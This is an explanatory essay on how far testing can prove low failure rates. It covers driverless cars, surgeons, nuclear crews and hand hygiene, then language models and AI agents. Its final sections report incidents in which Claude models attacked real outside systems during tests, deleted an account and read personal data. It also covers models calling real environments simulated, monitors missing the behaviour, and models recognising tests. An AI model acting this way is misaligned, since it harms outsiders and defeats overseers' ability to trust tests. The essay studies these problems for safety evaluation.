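Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of trials, but the proof then depends less on counting failures than on validating the model that produces them. Engineers can check much of a model in parts by comparing its cut-ins with traffic recordings, its braking distances with track tests and its sensor data with real camera footage.

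Another way to check a simulation is to use it to predict a fleet's crashes, then compare the prediction with what happens. Waymo's 183 injury crashes would be enough to test a prediction of its injury rate to within about 15%. Its two fatal crashes could reveal only a very large error in a predicted death rate, so any claim about deaths would still depend on parts of the model that real crashes had barely tested.

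A validated model of traffic remains useful when the driving software changes, whereas miles driven by the old version are much weaker evidence about the new one. Engineers could test each new version in the same simulated dangerous situations before releasing it. But a new version may drive into situations that the old one avoided, where nobody has yet compared the simulator with reality.

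## Why individual people cannot be shown reliable by testing either

The 3/p rule also applies to people. Someone who drives 13,500 miles a year for 63 years covers about 850,000 miles. If they do so without a fatal crash, the 95% upper confidence bound on their rate is 3 ÷ 850,000 per mile, or about 350 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. That is over 300 times the average American rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, and about 160 times the insurance institute's higher figure of 2.2.

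At 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a driver has a 99% chance of going a lifetime without one, and a driver ten times as dangerous has a 91% chance. Showing by driving alone that one person is no more dangerous than average would take 275 million miles, the same as for a driverless car, or more than 320 lifetimes of driving.

A ten-mile driving test shows almost nothing about deaths. Somebody who killed a person every 100 miles would still have a 90% chance of finishing it without killing anyone. Examiners look for much more common faults, such as failing to check a mirror, and assume that people who make few of them will also have few fatal crashes. No single driver's record is long enough to check this assumption, which is like the one that links Waymo's injuries to deaths. An examiner also cannot tell whether a learner who drives carefully during the test will later drive drunk.

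### Surgeons and their death rates

Surgeons are more likely to build up an informative record, because patients die far more often per operation than road users do per trip. In June 2013 the National Health Service in England began publishing death rates for individual surgeons. In a *Lancet* paper, Kate Walker and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine checked whether surgeons did enough operations for these figures to reveal a poor performer.

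Most surgeons did too few operations in a single year for their death rates to identify poor performers reliably. According to LSHTM's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013), heart surgeons did about 100 operations a year, but bowel cancer surgeons typically did about ten and would have needed ten times as many for the figures to identify even 60% of poor performers. Over three years, about three-quarters of heart and hip fracture surgeons had done enough operations, compared with only 17% of bowel cancer surgeons and 9% of surgeons who removed part of the gullet or stomach. Five years of data raised these last two shares to about a third.

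Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, repeated the exercise with the figures the health service had published by 2015. The first three columns of this table give their data, and the other two follow from the failure-free formula.

| Operation | Average death rate | Typical number per surgeon | Operations without a death needed to show a rate no higher than average | Chance of no deaths for a typical caseload at three times the average rate |
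|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gullet or stomach cancer | 4.5% | 23 | 65 | 4% |
| Colon cancer | 3.0% | 55 | 100 | 0.6% |
| Aortic aneurysm, planned | 2.2% | 32 | 135 | 11% |
| Hip replacement | 0.4% | 48 | 750 | 56% |
| Thyroid removal | 0.08% | 69 | 3,700 | 85% |
| Weight-loss surgery | 0.07% | 75 | 4,300 | 85% |

A colon cancer surgeon with three times the average death rate would almost certainly have some deaths, but so would most average surgeons, which makes the two hard to tell apart. Harrison and colleagues found that 55 operations give about a 20% chance of identifying the dangerous surgeon, and that a 90% chance requires more than 200. For thyroid and weight-loss surgery, a whole career is unlikely to include enough operations to detect a surgeon with five times the average death rate.

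The 20% figure is low partly because the limit is strict. The formula that Harrison and colleagues used flags a surgeon with 55 operations only after seven deaths, which an average surgeon would reach in about one of every 800 such records. A limit of five deaths would raise the chance of catching the dangerous surgeon to 56%, but it would also flag about 2.4% of average surgeons. If all 742 colon cancer surgeons in the data were average and had typical caseloads, about 18 of them would be flagged by chance.

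The health service had judged the performance of all but one surgeon acceptable across the six kinds of operation. Harrison and colleagues were not surprised, and warned that a death rate within the expected range is not reliable evidence of acceptable performance. Pancreatic surgery presents the same problem. *Feasibility of Comparing the Results of Pancreatic Resections between Surgeons* calculated that, if the limit is set to flag only one average surgeon in 1,000, a surgeon doing 50 operations a year must have more than five times the average death rate to be flagged.

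Both British studies recommend judging whole hospitals when individual surgeons do too few operations. This helps only if the hospital does many of them. *Assessing quality of hepato-pancreato-biliary surgery* uses a benchmark death rate of 2.7% for removing the head of the pancreas. A hospital that does 20 of these operations a year would stand out from that benchmark only if its death rate over two years reached 14.2%. One that does 100 a year would stand out at about 7%.

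Publishing the figures may still have done some good. LSHTM's *No evidence of ‘gaming’ following publication of patient death rates* describes a later study of planned bowel cancer surgery, which found that results improved after publication, with no sign that surgeons had manipulated their figures. The study was observational, so it could not establish that publication caused the improvement. But it could detect a change across surgeons as a group that most of their individual records would not have shown.

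### What a population's record can show about one person

Testing one driver for long enough to show that they are reliable would take 320 lifetimes, so licensing authorities rely on the record of drivers in general. A new driver has no record, but 100,000 new drivers will probably have about as many fatal crashes as the previous 100,000 did.

A group's test results can put a much tighter limit on its average failure rate than one member's results can put on his or her own. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) collected results from the simulator examinations that nuclear reactor operators take to keep their licences. The operators had failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks, or 1.1%, which puts the 95% upper bound on their average failure rate at 1.4%. For an operator who completed 30 such tasks without a failure, the same bound would be 9.5%. The group's figure applies only to examinations,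 and the NRC drew no conclusion from it about real accidents.

A group's average is a reasonable estimate for a new member if the newcomer was selected and trained in the same way as the people in the record, will do the same work in similar conditions, and is not known to the assessor to differ from them. For a 17-year-old driver, for example, the average for teenage drivers is a better guide than the average for all drivers. The estimate fails if a post starts to attract a different kind of applicant, for instance because it has become more valuable to someone who wants to abuse it.

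An average can be correct for a group and still may not describe anyone in it. Suppose that one in 1,000 employees in a certain post would abuse it, and the other 999 never would. An agency with 100,000 such employees can expect about 100 abusers and can plan its audits and insurance accordingly, but it cannot use the average to identify them. Each employee is either completely safe or far more dangerous than the average.

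Abusers can be told apart from other employees only slowly by their record on the job. If an abuser has a one-in-ten chance of acting in any given year, ten clean years reduce the chance that a particular employee is an abuser from one in 1,000 to about one in 2,900. If the job offered no opportunity for abuse during those years, the chance is still one in 1,000.

The average itself is hard to establish for an uncommon post. To show that fewer than one holder in 1,000 would abuse it, an assessor would need the records of about 3,000 past holders who all had the opportunity to abuse it and never did. If only 20 people have ever held the post and none abused it, the assessor can conclude only that the share of abusers is at most 14%.

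### Predicting human error in nuclear control rooms

The operators of nuclear plants need failure rates for people as well as for pumps, because the outcome of an accident can depend on whether a crew opens the right valve in time. Accidents are too rare to supply these rates, so analysts estimate them by human reliability analysis, which predicts the chance of an error from the task and the conditions in which people do it.

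One of the oldest methods is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttman set out in a handbook in 1983. The analyst breaks a task into small steps, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch, looks up an error probability for each, and adjusts these probabilities for influences such as stress. THERP also has rules for actions that depend on each other. If the dependence is high, a crew that has failed at the first action has at least an even chance of failing at the second.

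HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, starts from a short list of general task types. A routine, highly practised task has a basic error probability of 2%. The analyst then multiplies this by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely:

(maximum effect − 1) × (share of that effect present) + 1

Shortage of time, for example, can multiply the error probability by up to 11. If the analyst judges that half of this effect applies, the factor is 10 × 0.5 + 1 = 6, and the error probability rises to 12%. The arithmetic is exact, but it depends on the analyst's opinion that half of the effect applies.

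The numbers supplied with the methods also depend partly on judgement. *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010), from EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, explains that plants cannot feasibly collect data on the human failures that matter most. Every method therefore uses expert opinion to fill the gaps in the available simulator data.

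The methods can produce very low probabilities, especially when a crew has plenty of time or when several people would all have to fail. Many analysts therefore set a floor. EPRI proposes one in 10,000 for a simple action under time pressure or distraction, one in 100,000 for a familiar action with ample time, and one in a million when failure is almost inconceivable. EPRI also quotes NRC guidance suggesting a floor of about one in 100,000 for all the human failures in an accident sequence combined, on the grounds that analysts can hardly rule out causes they do not usually consider, such as a heart attack.

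These floors have no better basis than the estimates they correct. EPRI concedes that no existing floor rests on objective evidence, and when it surveyed six American utilities, their floors for a single action ranged from none to one in 1,000. EPRI also argues that the usual methods are sometimes too pessimistic. For example, the calculated chance that crews will fail to start cooling a reactor's suppression pool, which absorbs its heat, is typically about one in 100,000, even though they may have tens of hours to do it.

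The British regulator, ONR, tells its inspectors to look more closely at any claimed failure rate below one in 100,000, whether for one action or several combined. At such low rates, errors that nobody predicted could be the main danger. Demonstrating a rate of one in 100,000 by testing would take 300,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, or more than 21,000 for each of fourteen crews.

NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* reports the largest comparison of these predictions with real behaviour. Fourteen crews of licensed operators handled simulated accidents at a research centre in Halden, Norway, and 13 teams of analysts predicted, without knowing the results, how likely the crews were to fail at each action. Even excluding the highest and lowest prediction for each action, predictions for the same action differed by a factor of up to 100. No method was consistently more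 cautious than the others.

Many teams underestimated how likely crews were to fail at the hardest actions. In one scenario, a relief valve stayed partly open after the crew had closed it, and the crew had five minutes to shut a second valve behind it. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) reports that all seven crews succeeded when the control panel correctly showed that the first valve was open, and all seven failed when the panel showed that it was closed. One team, using a simplified version of THERP, had estimated a 2.5% chance of failure in the second case.

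If the indicator made no difference, such a clean split between two groups of seven crews would occur by chance about once in 3,400 times. A small sample can therefore reveal a very high failure rate. The split also shows that a crew's success in one situation may be a poor predictor of its performance in another that differs only by a single misleading light.

THERP's rules for dependence may have led analysts to err in the opposite direction, toward pessimism. In a scenario where the plant lost its supply of feedwater, seven of ten crews started emergency cooling too late to keep the steam generators from running dry. All seven started it within the next 25 minutes, although most teams of analysts had assumed that a crew that had failed once was more likely to fail again. The team mentioned above had given each crew a 31% chance of failing again. At that rate, all seven would still succeed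 7% of the time, so the result suggests that the prediction was too pessimistic but does not prove it.

Such a comparison cannot check predictions of very low failure rates. None of the 14 crews failed at one action, and NRC calculated a 90% range for its failure rate of one in 10,000 to 13%. Most of the analysts' predictions for the easier actions fell inside similarly wide ranges, including predictions that contradicted each other. A follow-up study in the US had only four crews, and the analysts' predictions for its easiest action differed by a factor of about 1,000. Three crews attempted that action and all succeeded, which puts an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate.

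The scenarios were deliberately harder than those in most safety analyses, so the failure rates do not describe everyday operation. The methods can still help engineers find a misleading indicator or an ambiguous instruction before it causes an accident. But the probabilities they produce describe typical crews in specified conditions, and the real crews in the comparison differed widely in how they communicated, divided the work and followed procedures.

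### Offices with few holders and grave decisions

Averages are least helpful for posts such as the leadership of a nuclear-armed state, which few people have held and in which one bad decision could kill millions. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If nuclear use were equally likely every year, independently of other years, 81 years without it would put the 95% upper bound on its probability at 3/81, or about 3.7% a year.

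That bound is far too high to be reassuring. At 3.7% a year, a child born today would have about a 96% chance of seeing nuclear weapons used within an 85-year life. Hellman, an engineer who applies risk analysis to nuclear deterrence, points out that even 1% a year would make a nuclear war more likely than not in that time. He would accept a rate of one in 100 million a year, comparable to the chance of an asteroid impact that causes human extinction. The record since 1945 is compatible with both rates. At 1% a year, the chance of 81 years without nuclear use is 44%. Demonstrating a rate of one in 100 million would take 300 million years without nuclear use.

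Analysts who want a more precise figure have to add other evidence. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* combines history with the views of experts and forecasters, and puts the chance at around 0.38% a year. At that rate, the chance over 85 years would still be 28%. Demonstrating a rate that low from the record alone would take nearly 800 years.

The assumptions behind the 3.7% are also doubtful. The chance of nuclear use has surely not been constant, since the number of nuclear-armed states has grown from one to nine and relations between them have changed repeatedly. Most years may carry almost no risk and a few crises nearly all of it, in which case the average over 81 years would be a poor guide to the next crisis. If leaders had seriously considered using nuclear weapons on ten occasions since 1945 and always refrained, the upper bound on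 the chance of use would be 26% per occasion.

The bound also depends on the starting date. Counting from just after the bombing of Nagasaki leaves out the only two uses of nuclear weapons in war. If the count began a few days earlier and treated the two bombings as one failure, the bound would rise to about 5.8% a year. A good argument for leaving them out is that no other country could retaliate at the time, but that argument is based on the conditions of use rather than on statistics.

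A sufficiently destructive war would also leave nobody to record it. People who examine their own history will always find that they survived, so their survival is weaker evidence than it appears that such a war is unlikely. This objection is much weaker for a limited use of nuclear weapons, because billions of people would survive to record it.

The 81 years cover dozens of leaders, along with the officers and advisers who might have stopped them and the rivals who threatened to retaliate, so they are not the record of any one person. Some of those leaders may have refrained only because of these other people. By the same method, eight years in office without using nuclear weapons shows only that a leader's yearly chance of using them is below about 31%.

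### Good conduct under observation

A longer record would not solve the problem if people behave differently when they know they are being watched. Hospitals can measure this effect because staff have many chances to clean their hands and often fail to. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* describes a study in a teaching hospital where some observers watched openly and others in secret. The researchers matched 3,047 pairs of observations by occupation, department, time and place. Staff cleaned their hands 78% of the time when they knew they were being observed and 55% of the time when they did not, so they failed about twice as often when unaware of the observer. The difference was 30 percentage points for nurses and 11 for doctors.

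Most of the open observers were nurses and most of the secret ones were medical students, so the two groups may have judged the same behaviour differently. Sensor data make this less likely to explain the whole gap. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that in an intensive care unit in São Paulo, human observers recorded a compliance rate of 64.7%, and electronic sensors working alongside them recorded 70.6%. The sensors recorded 40.3% when no observer was present. Those unobserved readings covered the whole day and night, so differences in workload may account for part of the fall.

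In *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026) compared the same morning hours on different days to control for the time of day. Dispensers in a German intensive care unit recorded every use of hand sanitiser. Staff used them 3.9 times per patient per hour when a student was observing and 2.6 times on days without an observer. Use rose as soon as each observation session began and fell back as soon as it ended.

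The student saw staff follow the rules 70% of the time. Rahe and colleagues estimate that the rate was 24% lower when staff were unobserved, or 53%. But a fall from 3.9 to 2.6 is a reduction of a third, which would put the unobserved rate at about 47%. The observer's identity also seems to matter, because a well-known hygiene specialist had consistently recorded rates of 80% to 85% in the same unit.

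A failure-free run under observation therefore bounds only the failure rate under observation. An assessor who knew how much worse people behave in private could correct for the difference, as these researchers did for hand hygiene. They could measure it because staff failed so often. For a grave act that one person in 10,000 would commit while watched, measuring the difference would require secretly watching tens of thousands of people who had the opportunity to commit it. (Developers have a similar problem with AI systems that recognise tests, which "What testing can show about language models and AI agents" discusses.)

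Good conduct by someone without power is even weaker evidence. If an accountant has worked for ten years without access to the company's money, those years contain no trials, so they put no upper bound on the probability that the accountant would embezzle if given access. Likewise, a candidate for high office may have served honestly for decades in posts that never offered the same opportunities for abuse. People who trust such a candidate must rely on other grounds, such as shared human psychology and the candidate's accountability to courts and voters.

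## What testing can show about language models and AI agents

Developers can test an AI system in ways they cannot test a person. They can run thousands of identical copies at once, restart each from the same state after every test, and repeat a situation with one detail changed. A language model can therefore complete more trials in an afternoon than a surgeon could perform operations in a lifetime.

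Suppose a fault makes a model give a dangerous answer in one conversation per million. By the 3/p rule, ruling out a rate that high at 95% confidence takes about 3 million test conversations without a failure. At ten seconds per conversation, one copy of the model would need 347 days, but 10,000 copies running in parallel would finish in 50 minutes.

A model exactly at that limit of one in a million would still give 1,000 dangerous answers a day if it had a billion conversations a day. To keep the expected number below one a day, the rate would have to be below one in a billion. Demonstrating that takes 3 billion conversations without a dangerous answer, which the 10,000 copies would need about five weeks to complete. This would be expensive, but far more practical than running a flight computer for 340,000 years. For short conversations, the harder problems are recognising the failures and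 making the tests resemble real use.

### Failures that the grader misses

People can't read 3 million conversations, so developers usually have another model grade them. If the grader catches a share s of the failures, testers will see failures at a rate of only p × s. The number of clean tests they need is therefore

n = 3 ÷ (p × s)

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests with no failures detected if the grader catches every failure. The number rises to 3.75 million if the grader catches 80% of failures, and to 30 million if it catches 10%.

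Testers also have to measure how reliably the grader catches failures. To show that it misses fewer than one in 100, they need about 300 known failures, and the grader must catch them all. If a failure is so rare that nobody has seen it, testers have to invent examples, which the grader may catch more easily than real ones. If the grader also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, it will raise about 3,000 false alarms in 3 million tests, and somebody has to check each one before testers can report that they found no failures.

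In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported running one of its monitors on the records of three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real outside systems during tests. The monitor would have caught two of them. In the third, which involved Claude Mythos 5, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning described its surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic gave the monitor the actions and their results without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

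Catching two incidents out of three gives a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 99% for the grader's detection rate. At the lower end, testers would need more than ten times as many clean tests as with a perfect grader. Other monitors, which Anthropic had recently built to detect models leaving their test environments, caught the behaviour reliably.

### Why long tasks cost more to test

An AI agent is a model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running a command, and using the results to choose the next one. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours each. Running 10,000 copies of a model could finish 3 million short conversations in 50 minutes, but at 20 hours a run, the same number of copies would need eight months to finish 3 million agent tasks. Testers also have to build an environment for the agent to act in, and the grader has to follow a record that may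 contain 2,000 actions.

An agent's actions depend on what it has already done, so a trial should be a whole task rather than a single action. The same is true of software that carries information over between restarts. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with an added reminder of which systems the task covered. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that each step of a long task can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve.

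Rare mistakes are more likely to occur in long tasks. An agent with a one-in-100,000 chance of a serious mistake at each action has about a 2% chance of making at least one during a 2,000-action task.

Developers' tests of agents are much smaller than their tests of short conversations. Anthropic routinely tests models on simulated versions of the incidents before release. In one of these tests, it ran 150 simulated hacking exercises and counted those in which the model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs and the newer Mythos 5.1 in 33%. A test of this size is easily large enough to detect that difference, but if a model had passed all 150 runs, the upper bound on its failure rate would still have been 2%. At a million such tasks a day, that would allow up to 20,000 failures daily.

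Repeating the same scenarios adds less information than it seems to. Anthropic's test for biased reasoning checks whether a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It uses 12 scenarios with five runs each. If all 60 runs were independent and showed no biased reasoning, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 5%. If the five runs of a scenario always turned out the same way, there would be only 12 independent trials, and the bound would be 22%.

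These exercises also make dangerous situations much more common than they are in real use. Rare-event sampling corrects for this with weights, but Anthropic does not know how often the conditions that provoked the harm arise in real use. Mythos 5.1's 33% would amount to about one harmful task in 3,000 if those conditions arose in one task in 1,000, but one in 300,000 if they arose in one task in 100,000. Anthropic adds that its automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour, so the 33% is probably too high for a fixed situation.

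### Estimating rates too low to sample

If 65,536 tests produce no failures, they can show only that the failure occurs less than about once in 22,000 trials. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate rates as low as one in a billion with the same number of tests. In this problem, which they called low-probability estimation, the tester specifies exactly how inputs are generated and which outputs count, then estimates a rate so low that ordinary sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

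Wu and Hilton used very small models, with one, two or four layers. The inputs were strings of random tokens, such as English words or hexadecimal characters, and the event they studied was the model choosing one particular token to come next. They selected tokens that the models chose between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and measured the true rates by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. The rarest tokens would appear only about four times in that many inputs, so their measured rates could easily be wrong by half.

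One study compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation as ways to estimate the probability that a model produces a particular token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the token more likely, and its estimate is zero if the search finds no input that produces the token. Activation extrapolation does not need to find such an input. It works with activations, the numbers inside the network from which the model calculates its output.

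In the main version, Wu and Hilton recorded the activations for a sample of inputs and split each record into the part that pushed most directly toward the chosen token and everything else. They then combined every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these artificial records that would produce the token. The calculation is valid only if the two parts vary independently, but the split guarantees only that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition.

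Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was generally the more accurate of the two. Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation because it might work when failing inputs are too hard to find.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, identified a problem with how Wu and Hilton had scored the methods. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, the penalty was

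p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high receives 1.4. The heavier penalty for underestimates suits safety work, but an estimate of zero receives an infinite penalty. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester facing a real rare failure would not know. Parulekar and Liu devised a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

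They also developed a new method that, like subset simulation, approaches the rare event through a chain of more common ones, but works on activations. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat the earlier activation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A cautious regulator might therefore prefer the earlier method, but would need some assurance that it also overestimates for models whose true rates nobody can measure.

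Both studies tested cases much simpler than the failures that worry developers most. They used models with at most four layers and a single-token event. A harmful answer can take countless forms, and nobody can specify the exact probability of each question users might type.

### Predicting the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the riskiest queries in a small test to predict how a model would behave across many more queries. They studied each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question. This probability can be far too low to measure by sampling. But a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, so a tester can find the chance of a specified answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

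A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a particular behaviour. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities in a sample rise predictably as the number of queries grows. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a billion, the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 10 million, and the riskiest of 10,000 has one in 100,000. Each tenfold increase in queries raises the maximum a hundredfold. If the trend continues, the riskiest of a million queries will produce the behaviour one time in ten. A tester who collected one answer to each of the 10,000 queries would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

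The forecasts successfully predicted the emergence of several undesirable behaviours, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and attempts to gain power, at up to 1,000 times the number of queries tested. At that range, a test of a million queries could support a forecast for a billion. The thousandfold range describes how far ahead the forecasts worked, not the margin of error for any single forecast.

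The method resembles predicting crashes from near misses and has a similar weakness. If the model fails only when a query contains a certain phrase, and no test query contains anything like it, the trend will not predict the failure. The method also requires the queries in use to come from the same mix as the test queries, which is hard to guarantee when users choose what to send.

### Users who look for failures

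Some users of language models search for inputs that make the models fail, whereas pedestrians do not study a driverless car to find out when it will fail to brake. Wu and Hilton warn that when users change the inputs in this way, very rare failures can become much more common.

Suppose a model has a billion conversations a day, and on average one of them contains a phrase that causes a dangerous answer. The model has a 99.7% chance of passing a test of 3 million typical conversations. If someone then publishes the phrase and 10,000 people use it the next day, the failure rate will rise to one in 100,000, even though the model has not changed and the test result was correct for the conversations it sampled.

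By the 3/p rule, a model that fails with probability p on each independent attempt has about a 95% chance of failing at least once in 3/p attempts. A model that fails on one attempt in 10,000 is therefore likely to fail for anyone who makes 30,000 attempts. To learn how well a model withstands such users, testers have to measure how much effort skilled people or automated searches need to find a failure, because the average failure rate in ordinary conversations doesn't show this.

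### Seven runs on the real internet

Anthropic's incidents show another way tests can differ from use. Each incident began as a cybersecurity exercise in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine. The model was given a fictional scenario and told it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access to the real internet. One outside company had built all the exercises. The four incidents involved seven runs because a model attacked the same real company in four runs of one exercise.

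| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | The model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model entered a security company's database. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The model mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded user data and deleted an account. |
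| Internal research model | 1 | The model broke into an outside system, then stopped when it concluded that its target was real. |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | The model could not reach its target or abort the task. It broke into an outside system and read someone's personal information. |

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet. It found three of the four incidents but overlooked a group of records that included the fourth. It then scanned 481 million records of many kinds and flagged 9.2 million for review by a Claude model, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

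Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but most of those runs gave the model no chance to attack a real system, so they don't test whether it would. Six of the seven runs belong to the first three incidents. Dividing those six by the 141,000 records in the first search gives one in 23,500, and even those records may include many runs without internet access.

### When a model treats a situation as a test

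Anthropic at first attributed the attacks mainly to models believing that real systems were part of the exercise, but later decided it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements. To check those statements, it showed each piece of evidence from the Mythos 5 incident to separate copies of the same model, without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified its surroundings as real in its written reasoning after only about 1% of its actions.

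The internal research model spent much longer testing whether the internet was real. Separate copies judged that 66% of its evidence indicated a real system, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model wrongly concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation. One possible reason, Anthropic suggests, is that many training environments are simulations, so models may favour that conclusion when they are uncertain.

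Anthropic expects more capable models to become better at recognising tests and behaving well only during them, as hospital staff clean their hands more often when someone is watching. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and never fails in those. Only the remaining tests are informative, and the number needed becomes

n = 3 ÷ (p × s × (1 − r))

If the model recognises 90% of its tests as tests and the grader catches 80% of failures, showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes 37.5 million clean tests instead of 3 million. This assumes that the unrecognised tests are otherwise typical. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean tests can show that the rate is this low.

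In Anthropic's incidents, the models made the opposite error, treating real systems as part of a test and behaving badly. The pattern was similar in the simulated exercises, where Mythos 5 described the whole environment as simulated in 76% of the runs in which it did severe harm. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but described the people or accounts it met as bots or actors. Mythos 5.1 and another new model, Opus 5, did severe harm only after stating that the environment was simulated.

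This could mean that the models would behave well whenever they thought a situation was real, but there is little evidence for that. Mythos 5 had only about 27 runs without severe harm. Even if it had thought the situation was real in all 27, the upper bound on its rate of severe harm in such situations would be about 11%. For Mythos 5.1, which had about 100 runs without severe harm, the bound would be 3% at best.

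A model's statement that a situation is simulated may also be an excuse for its action rather than the cause. Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 settled on its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of replays, as before. It abandoned the original route when told unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

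Testers cannot easily tell which situations a model regards as real. They can read its reasoning or question it, but Anthropic found that models do not always write down everything that influences them, and that small changes in a question can change the answer. Testers can also look for evidence in the model's internal activations.

### Carrying a result from one situation to another

Anthropic tested its models in three kinds of simulated situation. The first was a set of hacking exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. The second was a set of tasks that the models could complete only by crossing the boundary of a restricted environment. The third was a simplified version of a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

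| Model | Severe harm in a hacking exercise | Attempt to leave a restricted environment | Attack on a simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Testers who had used only the last scenario would have found no failures in any of these models. That scenario could expose a badly behaved model, because a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried out the attack in 38% of runs. The published margin of error, from 26% to 52%, matches a sample of about 50 runs. If the other models also had 50 runs each, their clean results would put an upper bound of about 6% on their failure rates in that scenario, but no bound on their failure rates in the hacking exercises.

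A small change within one situation can matter as much. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which Opus 4.7 found the real company's website, the model engaged with the site in about 69% of replays. The rate fell to 23% when the site carried a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when the operator gave an explicit instruction. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays of each version, so the zero result gives an upper bound of about 6% on the rate, but only for tasks that include the instruction.

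An assessor who extends a clean test to new conditions has to assume something about how the two failure rates compare, for example that the model fails at most k times as often in use as in the tests. Under that assumption, the number of clean tests needed rises from 3/p to 3k/p. For hand hygiene, k was about two.

For an AI agent, k may have no useful upper limit. Anthropic replayed one turn from each of three incidents with Opus 5 in place of the original model. Opus 5 declined to continue 100% of the time in the first situation, about half the time in the second and almost never in the third. A tester who had seen only the first situation would have observed a failure rate of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any k. The replays were somewhat artificial because Opus 5 was continuing from another model's actions, but the instructions and surroundings came from real tests.

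Testing more kinds of situation helps only if testers think of the right ones. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added such exercises and expects that other gaps remain.

### What safety cases are meant to add

Developers who want to rely on test results have to justify the assumptions that connect those results to real use. In many safety-critical industries, they do this in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

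OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before they continue training their most advanced models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity.

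OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the evidence the company now collects. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before staff can use the model for ordinary work, and another before its public release, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

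Some of this evidence comes from testing the model, including how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning. OpenAI also replays records of real programming work by its staff. These should match real use better than invented tasks do, but they cannot show what would have happened if the new model had acted differently from the old one. OpenAI also has outsiders test its most capable models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce independently evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring.

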